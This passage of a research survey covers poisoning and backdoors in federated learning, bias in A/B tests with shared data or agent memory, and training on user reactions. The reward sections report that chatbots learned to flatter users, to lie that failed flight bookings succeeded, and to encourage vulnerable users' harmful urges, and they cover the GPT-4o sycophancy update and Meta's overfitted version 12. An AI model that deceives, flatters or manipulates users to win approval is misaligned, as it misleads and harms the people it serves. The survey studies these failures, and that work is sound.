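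They supported the low figures with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, which comes to $2.5 million for 100,000 phones and more than $6 billion for 250 million. The attacker could instead rent or build a network of infected phones, but would have to avoid malware scanners and keep the code working through every update of the app. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of phones, but could probably control the server too. But the percentages come from surveys and discussions among specialists, and nobody had counted compromised clients in a working system.

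Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging with no defence usually produced a working model at these shares. The table shows the accuracies they highlight.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

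The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because the paper's detailed results give losses of about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning. The nine-point loss on the shopping records also does not seem harmless.

Plain averaging withstands poisoning because the server rarely picks a compromised client. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and each round samples 50 clients, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised one. But Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that production systems may sample up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, 39% of rounds would include a compromised client, and they acknowledge that a single such client can stop an undefended model from learning.

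Their case is much stronger for systems that use norm-bounding, a defence that needs little computation. The server shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, so one client in a round of 50 can move the average by at most a fiftieth of that limit. With this defence and realistic shares of attackers, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point. More complicated defences, which compare every client's change with every other's, take far more computation and gave no clear advantage. Even after 5,000 rounds of slow model poisoning by 0.1% of clients, ten times the realistic share, norm-bounding kept the loss of accuracy under five points. Capping the number of examples each device may contribute also worked well against data poisoning, because the strongest of those attacks relied on huge amounts of false data.

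Federated learning among organisations, such as banks or hospitals, involves at most about a hundred clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought model poisoning was unlikely there because the clients are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. In their tests, false data from a small share of the banks' customers had no effect, even with plain averaging.

### Replies from backdoors and malware

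Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor is easier to plant because it has to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs, and honest clients may have little data about those inputs. In an appendix, they report that simple false labels can plant a backdoor despite the best available defences, although similar labels barely affect overall accuracy. Even if their whole argument is right, companies still have to worry about backdoors.

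Their measure of harm also misses most of the damage when a model trains well and then collapses, as in Pang and colleagues' experiment, because it compares only the highest accuracy reached in any round, with and without the attack. The 5,000-round run partly addresses this, but it tested slow, continuous poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assumed that companies can block fake accounts, because a company with millions of them has more urgent problems than federated learning. *XFED* (2026) argues that attackers don't need fake clients, because silent malware on real devices is a more realistic way to reach a significant share of users. In its attack, each infected device computes its own poisoned change without communicating with the others, so defenders have no coordination to detect. This removes one practical difficulty, but Shejwalkar and colleagues had already considered infected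 phones and thought them too expensive to run in large numbers. Whether malware could reach 0.01% or 10% of one app's users is still a matter of judgement.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, accept much of the sceptical case but test backdoors. They criticise earlier studies for letting attackers take part in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. In their own tests, the server chose clients at random, clients had different kinds of data, and some devices were slow or unreliable. They measured average attack success over the last tenth of training so that a single lucky round couldn't inflate the result.

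Under these conditions, several attacks that had looked almost universally effective became weak or erratic, especially on tables of hospital and shopping records. One attack on the shopping records worked well when malicious clients made up a particular share of the total, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, so an operator would probably have noticed. Several backdoors still succeeded often on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

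Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% to 10% of clients were malicious, at least ten times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Even at 1% of 100 clients, the lone attacker takes part in one round in ten. Chen and colleagues also used no defences and left out their results on overall accuracy because these were incomplete. The two studies therefore hardly contradict each other. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks on overall accuracy do little when the malicious share is very small, while Chen and colleagues found that some backdoors work when it is larger. Neither study establishes how well a backdoor would survive norm-bounding if one phone in 10,000 were compromised.

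Many companies may have no defence against poisoning. Chen and colleagues list nine federated-learning platforms and simulators from industry, and seven of them include no such defence. Companies that use these tools could add their own, so the list is only indirect evidence about deployed systems.

The sceptics' percentages are a poor guide to chatbots and coding assistants that learn from their users. An attacker on Gboard has to buy or infect phones, whereas anyone can open an account with a coding assistant and start producing sessions. Percentages may also be the wrong unit for large language models, because about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a 2025 experiment, covered later. However, a company that trains on its own logs can read the data first and limit how much each account contributes, much as Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for devices. An attacker could get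 around such a limit by using many accounts, as with the chatbot filters.

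## 2023–2026: A/B tests whose arms train on each other's data

Companies experiment on live users because offline tests, which use stored data, often fail to predict what users will do. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) notes that researchers have repeatedly reported disagreements between offline and live results. A log from the current recommender contains reactions only to what that recommender showed, so the company can't use it to learn whether a user would have watched a different film. An A/B test avoids this problem because users react to what each version shows them.

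Simulated users are a possible substitute for real ones. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulations in which AI agents played customers with the results of 67 past marketing tests. With an off-the-shelf language model, the simulations systematically overstated effect sizes. Calibrating them on data from before each test cut the squared prediction error about 77-fold. But *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that past tests can show that simulated users are a bad substitute but can't confirm that a simulation will be right about an untried change, which is when a company would most like to use it.

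A live test can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as happened with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. Even a test with the right metric can mislead, because the versions being compared usually train on data from each other's users.

### Why the arms have to be independent

Comparing two groups of users gives the true effect of a change only if one user's outcome does not depend on which arm another user is in. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Jeunen borrows an example from farming trials, in which rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot into an untreated one. The untreated plot then grows better too, so the comparison understates the fertiliser's effect.

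Pooled training data has a similar effect, because each user's recommendations then depend partly on what the other arm's users clicked. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm's performance depends partly on data that its competitor generated. Leaving the models unchanged during the test doesn't always prevent this bias because, as Jeunen points out, they may still use inputs, such as learned descriptions of users and products, that keep updating from everyone's behaviour.

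Jeunen thinks most A/B tests of machine-learning models on web platforms break the assumption, though he offers no count. A shared log is the simplest to build and gives every model more data. Many companies also care more about improving a metric than about measuring precisely how much each change improved it.

### When the test picks the wrong winner

An imprecise measurement can make the worse version look better. Suppose a website recommends one of two cleaning firms to each customer. Firm A satisfies 80% of customers and firm B 60%, but the site has to learn this from ratings. A greedy algorithm tries each firm once, then always recommends the one with the higher average rating. An exploring algorithm does the same, except that it picks a firm at random for 10% of customers.

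There is a 12% chance that A's first customer is unhappy and B's first customer is happy. The greedy algorithm then never recommends A again, because A's average stays at zero and B's can never fall that low. Running alone, the greedy algorithm satisfies at most 77.6% of customers on average. The exploring algorithm eventually identifies A as better, sends only 5% of its customers to B, and satisfies 79%.

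The site compares the two algorithms in an A/B test with pooled ratings. The exploring arm keeps trying both firms, and its ratings correct the greedy algorithm's mistake. The greedy arm then sends everyone to A and satisfies 80%, one percentage point more than the exploring arm. If the company launches the greedy algorithm on this evidence, the old ratings will still favour A, but the site will no longer explore when new firms join.

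Jeunen found the same reversal in a simulation with five algorithms and 11 items, with click rates from 5% to 15%. When the algorithms trained on pooled data, the greedy methods did very well and the one that explored at random did worst. When each trained only on its own data, the random method came second, behind Thompson sampling, which also explores. Jeunen presents the simulation only as an illustration, and each algorithm had two million turns to learn about the 11 items, far more data per item than a real shop has.

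*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* shows when the reversal happens, with proofs for several standard algorithms. The pooled test favours the worse algorithm on average if that algorithm explores too little, but still picks the right winner if it explores too much. Companies usually raise a new version's share of traffic in steps, so the paper also proposes watching overall performance during the rollout. If performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users, the test has probably ranked the two algorithms wrongly. In the cleaning example, though, the fall might come only at the last step, because data from even a small exploring arm eventually corrects the greedy one.

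Pooling can also hide the merits of a good version. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue that a small arm is at a disadvantage because the current version gets most of the traffic and so generates most of the training data. They work at the games platform Roblox and describe a new thumbnail format that, in two separate phases of its launch, had no significant effect in tests beforehand but improved the metrics afterwards. Changes to ranking formulas also did better after launch than in tests. The paper gives no figures. Creators had also redrawn their thumbnails to suit the new format, so shared training data may explain only part of the difference.

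### Three ways to keep the arms apart

Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies. In the first, each arm trains only on its own users' data. In the second, the company puts similar users, such as everyone in one country, into the same arm, so that most of the data relevant to a user comes from that user's own arm. The third splits items as well as users, and people in one arm see only that arm's items.

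Their model of a user's outcome has three parts:

outcome of user i = β(a) + δ(a) × M + Σ w(i, j) × γ(a, b), summed over all other users j.

Here a is the algorithm that serves user i, and b is the one that serves user j. β is the algorithm's basic quality, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is how much it gains from each item. The weight w(i, j) measures how much user j's behaviour informs user i's recommendations, and γ(a, b) is how much algorithm a gains from data that algorithm b generated.

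Suppose two algorithms are identical except that the new one explores more. The new one's data is worth 3 points to whichever algorithm trains on it, and the old one's data is worth 1. Each user's weights add up to 1, and half the users are in each arm.

| Design | Gain in new arm | Gain in old arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm serves everyone (the true effect) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pooled data | 2 | 2 | 0 |
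| Each arm trains on its own data | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Similar users together, with 10% of influence crossing between arms | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The pooled test finds no difference because the old algorithm benefits from the new one's exploration as much as the new one does. Training each model only on its own arm's data recovers only half of the true effect, since each model has half as much to learn from. Splitting the items between the arms as well gives the same result here, but it would add another error if one algorithm gained more than the other from a large catalogue.

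Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items and compared four recommenders in pairs. In the worst cases, pooled data exaggerated nearly tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. All three remedies reduced the error at the main settings. Splitting users and items reduced it most and grouping similar users least, but this ranking depended on the algorithms being compared.

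Every remedy has drawbacks. Training each model only on its own arm's data weakens both models, and it weakens the smaller arm's model more, which creates a new bias. A company can avoid that bias by comparing two equal arms drawn from a larger population and leaving everyone else out, but both models then learn from even less data. The engineering is also expensive. If a ranking formula uses the number of likes, the company has to count likes separately for each arm, and it may have to train and store two copies of every neural network that supplies an input. Large platforms run many tests at once, and Zheng and Zhao say the cost can be prohibitive at scale.

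Grouping similar users avoids leaving the models with too little training data, but it gives fewer independent units to compare, so the results are less precise. It also depends on how separate the groups are, and people in different countries watch some of the same videos. Splitting the items leaves users with a smaller catalogue, so the company has to assume that performance with part of the catalogue predicts performance with all of it.

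Companies can also run a switchback experiment, which switches the whole service back and forth between versions. Only one version runs at a time, but its effects can continue after the switch. For example, a user may see a product under one version and buy it under the next. Outside conditions can also skew the comparison, since umbrella sales will be higher under a version that happens to run in a rainy week.

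### What happened in the control countries

Brennan and colleagues looked for symbiosis bias in a live test on a recommender with millions of users. The test assigned 25% of traffic, by country, to a treatment that boosted recently published items. As mentioned earlier, users whose algorithm had not changed also began to consume more recent content.

If shared data caused that change, it should have been largest in the control countries whose tastes overlapped most with those of treated countries. Brennan and colleagues measured overlap by the items that people in both countries had engaged with before the test. Control countries with more overlap did engage more with recent items, while the correlation among treated countries was close to zero. A worldwide fashion for new releases, spreading among countries with similar tastes, would probably have produced a correlation in both groups, so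 the near-zero result is some evidence against that explanation. Assignment by country also makes it less likely that control users found the items through friends in the treatment arm.

However, the analysis compares countries before and during the test, and the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of overlap. They acknowledge that the analysis does not rigorously establish how well grouping by country reduces the bias. The test is better evidence that symbiosis bias exists on a real service than of how large it is.

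### Weighting the shared records

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) tries to remove the bias while keeping the pooled data. Si's example is a video service that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a user will finish the video and the predicted time they will spend watching it. The treatment gives more weight to watching time, so it recommends more long videos. The pooled data then contains more long videos than the control would produce alone, but fewer than the treatment would.

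Si trains a separate model for each arm on all the records, but counts some records more than others. If p is the share of users in the treatment arm and x describes the user and the recommended item, the weights are

P(treatment | x) / p for the treatment model, and P(control | x) / (1 − p) for the control model.

P(treatment | x) is the probability that a pooled record with features x came from the treatment arm. Suppose both arms contribute the same number of records, and long videos make up 30% of control data and 60% of treatment data, and so 45% of the pool. Two thirds of the long-video records came from the treatment arm, so each of these records gets a weight of (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 4/3 in the treatment model and (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3 in the control model.

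| | Control data | Treatment data | Pool | Weight in treatment model | Weight in control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long videos | 30% | 60% | 45% | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Short videos | 70% | 40% | 55% | 8/11 | 14/11 |

The weights restore the share of long videos that each version would have produced alone: 45% × 4/3 = 60% for the treatment model and 45% × 2/3 = 30% for the control model. Both models can be trained on every record. By a standard measure for weighted samples, 1,000 pooled records are equivalent to about 917 equally weighted ones for each model, whereas separate logs would leave each with 500. Si proves that no other weights restore the right mix with less variance.

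Si compared the method with three others in simulated tests of 1.28 million users, repeating each test 100 times. One alternative was to freeze both models at the start of the test. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation across repeated tests. The last column gives the share of tests in which two identical algorithms showed a significant difference, which should be about 5%.

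| Method | Average error, half of users treated | Spread | Average error, a fifth treated | Spread | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Frozen models | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |

Weighting had the smallest average error in both cases. Separate data did nearly as well with equal arms but much worse when the treatment arm was small. A more serious problem with separate data is false alarms. Two models trained separately drift apart by chance, and the same drift affects everyone in an arm. The usual formula for uncertainty treats users as independent, so it gave a margin of error roughly 15 times too small. Weighting has a milder form of the same problem, with a false alarm rate of about 10% for finishing rates and watching time but 45%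 for the share of short videos. Si concludes that both methods need new ways of calculating uncertainty.

The weights are also hard to obtain, because nobody knows P(treatment | x) in advance. Si trains an extra model to guess which arm each record came from and argues that rough guesses are good enough. A small neural network was enough in the simulation, where ten numbers and the type of video described each record. Real recommenders can use billions of features, as Si notes, and Brennan and colleagues doubt that companies can easily estimate such probabilities. If some feature reveals the arm, the extra model guesses perfectly. In a test with equal arms, every weight then becomes either 2 or 0, and each model trains only on its own arm's data. The company also has to train two full models for every test.

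### A biased measurement and a degraded model

All these studies deal with biased measurement, in which the test gives the wrong size or direction of an effect. A separate harm is a degraded model, which results when an arm produces misleading records and the company leaves them in the pool after the test. Either can happen without the other. In the cleaning example, every rating is accurate and the pooled ratings improve the greedy algorithm's recommendations, but the comparison between the arms is wrong.

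For the opposite case, suppose that half of all users get the earlier trial layout, which hides the "buy" button on small phones, for 14 days. The results correctly show that sales have fallen, and the company rejects the layout. But about 23% (50% × 14/30) of the small-phone records in a 30-day training window now come from people who could not buy what they were looking at. A short canary release would have spoiled far fewer records. A test with equal arms needs many users to give a clear answer, so a faulty arm produces many bad records.

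A method that corrects the measurement may not protect the model. Keeping each arm's data separate does protect it, if the company discards the faulty arm's log when the test ends. Si's weights can fail completely if x describes the user and the product but leaves out the layout. The same kinds of record then appear in both arms, so every weight is close to 1 and the control model learns from the false lack of interest at nearly full weight. Si notes that when the treatment directly changes how users respond, the extra model must also take the response as an input. It could then learn that a visit ending in a purchase probably came from the arm with a working button.

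*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) measures how pooled data affects models in live service. The researchers work at Dable, an advertising company that bids for ad space in automatic auctions. A bidder gets a training record only from an auction it wins, so each version's choice of ad and price determines which records exist. The researchers' filter keeps a record from the other arm only if the model that will train on it ranks the same ad highly enough and would not have bid much less. The company sets both limits. In simulation, the trained models' choices departed from those of a clean reference model by 6.6 on the researchers' scale with pooled data, 0.8 with separate data and 0.5 with a strict filter that kept 22% of the other arm's records.

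For the live test, the reference model served all the traffic for two days and trained on the results. It then shared traffic with the older version for two days, which produced a mixed log. The researchers trained four more models on different parts of that log and ran all five side by side for three days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the pooled model, and 10.74 for the model trained only on its own arm's data. For the two filtered models, it was 20.02 and 24.94.

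These results are weak evidence that pooling degraded a model. The test covered a single advertiser, and the 95% intervals overlap, at 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and 5.95 to 20.08 for the pooled model. The model with separate data departed from the reference almost as far as the pooled one, so the other arm's records can't be the whole explanation. Oh and colleagues count any departure from the reference as an error, which is sensible for measuring the reference model's performance but doesn't show that the pooled model is worse. An advertiser might even prefer the pooled model, which paid less per click and got clicks on 3.13% of its ads, compared with 1.19% for the reference.

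Google's outage with the input stuck at −1 shows how bad records degrade later models, but a routine code change caused that fault, not an A/B test. None of these studies of A/B tests measures how a faulty arm's records affect the models trained afterwards, so they don't show how often such records degrade later models or how much harm they do.

### Agents that share stored memory

Language-model agents often store notes and read them in later sessions. If both arms of a test share these notes, one arm can affect the other immediately, without retraining. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) presents a scenario in which version B completes four percentage points more tasks than version A, but the gain fades within two weeks of B's release to everyone. Both versions had been reading and writing the same memory, so B could have been relying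 on notes that A wrote. The post names no company and doesn't show that this has happened.

Whether two arms share memory depends on how the company assigns users to them. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each stored memory to one user's account. Assigning whole accounts to arms therefore keeps the arms' memories separate. If a test assigns each session separately, the same person ends up in both arms, and memories stored in one carry over to the other. The blog post *experimentation is the missing evaluation layer for agent memory* recommends assigning by person for this reason. It also recommends freezing any values that the memory system learns from use, because otherwise the control arm changes during the test. When colleagues share one memory, the whole team has to be in the same arm.

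Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, found this kind of contamination in their own experiments, which used standard question sets and no live users. They were testing whether an agent system answers better when it can look up its earlier reasoning. The system searched its memory for similar questions, so a repeated run found its own previous answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored entry. Correcting for this lowered the score on one question set from 0.2949 to 0.2282.

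Another apparent gain, of 37 percentage points, arose because the team had fixed the step that extracts the chosen answer in only one arm. After all the corrections, memory raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6. The questions were largely unrelated, and once the researchers had cleared the memory between runs, it could supply material for only about a quarter of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful memory is to a person who comes back every day.

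Two of their checks would also suit live tests. One is to search the memory with the test questions before starting, since any close match means the arms are not starting fresh. The other is to confirm that memory works in the arm that should have it and is absent from the other, because a broken memory also looks empty. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, prevents the problem by giving every combination of model, condition, run and code repository its own memory.

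Stored notes can also outlast a test. If a faulty version writes that a customer wants all prices in dollars, the note stays in the customer's account after the company withdraws that version, and the next version reads it. To delete such notes, the company needs a record of which arm wrote them, and a user label alone does not provide one. Mem0, a memory service that *Isolated but Exposed* also examines, can label each memory with the user, the agent, the session and the application. A company could give each arm its own agent label and remove the faulty arm's notes in one step. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, which is meant to defend against attackers, recommends similar partitions and a tamper-evident history of every change to memory. That history would also help a company find notes that its own experiment had corrupted.

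## 2024–2026: User reactions as a reward signal

An A/B test uses people's reactions to choose between finished versions of a model. Some companies also turn those reactions into a reward signal and train the model to raise it. They cost the company almost nothing to collect and come from the product's actual users. But people can sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them, and training on that approval leads the model to give more answers like it.

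### From a click to a reward

Some reactions are ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Others are signs of continued use, such as whether the user replies within ten minutes or comes back the next day. Programming tools can also record whether a user accepts a suggested edit and whether that edit is still in the code later.

Cursor's Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, is a simple case. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

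0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when the user will probably reject the suggestion. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the suggestion's size. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

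The algorithm needs user reactions to the current model's suggestions, so after each update Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Every training step is therefore also a production experiment, and Cursor uses the results directly in the next step.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, but chatbot ratings are much rarer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers therefore trained a reward model, a second model that predicts the reaction and can score any reply, including one that no user has seen. They trained it on a million past replies and the conversations that led to them, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough examples to learn from.

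The reward model's average score predicted the rate of hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both click hearts and come back.

### Why sincere reactions mislead

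Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their business plans are sound. An agreeable answer gets a thumbs-up from 8% of users and a thumbs-down from 1%. An accurate answer, which points out the flaws, gets a thumbs-up from 5% and a thumbs-down from 2%. If a thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no rating as 0, the agreeable answer has an average reward of 0.07 and the accurate one 0.03, so training favours the agreeable answer.

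Every rating in this example is sincere, so using Ju and colleagues' methods for finding trolls would remove nobody. Collecting more ratings would only give more precise estimates of the same two averages. More than nine in ten users clicked nothing, and the reward contains no information about what they thought or what happened to the businesses.

The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human judges without giving better answers. Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

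Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions from users. They combined the predicted chance of a heart with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live A/B test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
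| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn to users who had typed something unclear. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The rate of hearts had improved and did not reveal these behaviors, which the researchers noticed by reading replies.

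The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The 9.7% gain is less certain than the paper suggests because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though Meta assigned whole users to the versions. This usually makes the margin of error too small.

Users also rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

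Praise that users type has a similar problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. Prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In one collection, many of the prompts that drew praise came from people who were trying to get around a chatbot's safety rules and praised it when it complied. Liu and colleagues also used the content of complaints to write better answers for training, which improved results on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

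### Simulated users who are easy to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had already tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. Language models played the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had trained to be safe. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

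In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot was claiming that bookings had succeeded or trying to talk users out of travelling. In another setting, users asked for support with urges such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage these urges in users who rewarded it for doing so.

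At first, Williams and colleagues had every simulated user reward bad answers, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. They then made only 2% of users in that setting easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from details in their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other users appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor triggered by the description of a vulnerable person, although no attacker had planted it.

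A company would have trouble noticing such a model. It scored about the same as the original chatbot on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, since the affected users were pleased.

The researchers tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, a subtler behaviour that the filter was worse at recognizing.

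The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to have exploitable weaknesses, so the study can't be used to estimate how often live training would produce such behaviour. It does show that a small group of users can be enough to teach a model this behaviour, and that a model can behave this way even when its average results are good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model, which it evaluates before launch. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One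 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

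The business-plan example shows how individually harmless changes can do damage together. Suppose the main reward favours the accurate answer by 0.02. User ratings favour the agreeable answer by 0.04, so adding them with a weight of 0.4 shifts the total towards that answer by 0.016. A second change shifts it by another 0.01. The accurate answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both, the agreeable answer wins by 0.006, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

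OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good. Its offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing concludes that the company had not run the right tests. The small A/B test also favoured the update. OpenAI normally judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now also part of the training reward. A model that had learned to attract undeserved approval would therefore tend to do well in the test. Similarly, when a logging fault corrupts both the training data and the test data, a model that has learned from the corrupted data tends to do well in the test.

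Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off. The update had good measurements, and the company chose to launch it despite the testers' impressions. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that A/B testers had preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. The newspaper is firmer than OpenAI about the cause, reporting that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges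 that users liked. OpenAI's published account does not compare the model with and without the new reward, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt that night (the instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours and reached free users first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

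Flattery that pleases someone in one reply may become irritating over many conversations. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI said the restored version gave more balanced answers. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but the harm it describes occurred over months, while HH was in use for only a few days.

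OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a release even when nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the launch decision that failed in April, but they still depend on managers being willing to overrule favourable test results.

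### Meta's failed version 12

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the Meta chatbots that let people talk to invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight of these versions after a public launch in July 2024. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of those eight increased both engagement breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) and engagement depth (how much they used them once they had started). The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

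Version 12 was the exception. Before release, Meta had a reward model compare each new version's replies with the previous version's on the same prompts. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, which looked like an unusually large improvement, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

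Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the reward model. A reward model is reliable only for replies that resemble those it was trained on. Optimizing hard against it produces unusual replies that it scores too highly, so the score keeps rising after the replies stop improving. Version 12 also overused emojis, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which did very well.

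Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. But Meta derived the limit from a single failure and changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time, so 65% may not suit another company.

The team had also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as continuing a conversation or giving a thumbs-up. It found four biases in them:

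- Users often skip rating a useful clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so the models favour long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common, so the models reward flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others. A model can predict reactions from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
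- A user who was already happy may approve of a poor reply, and the models give too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

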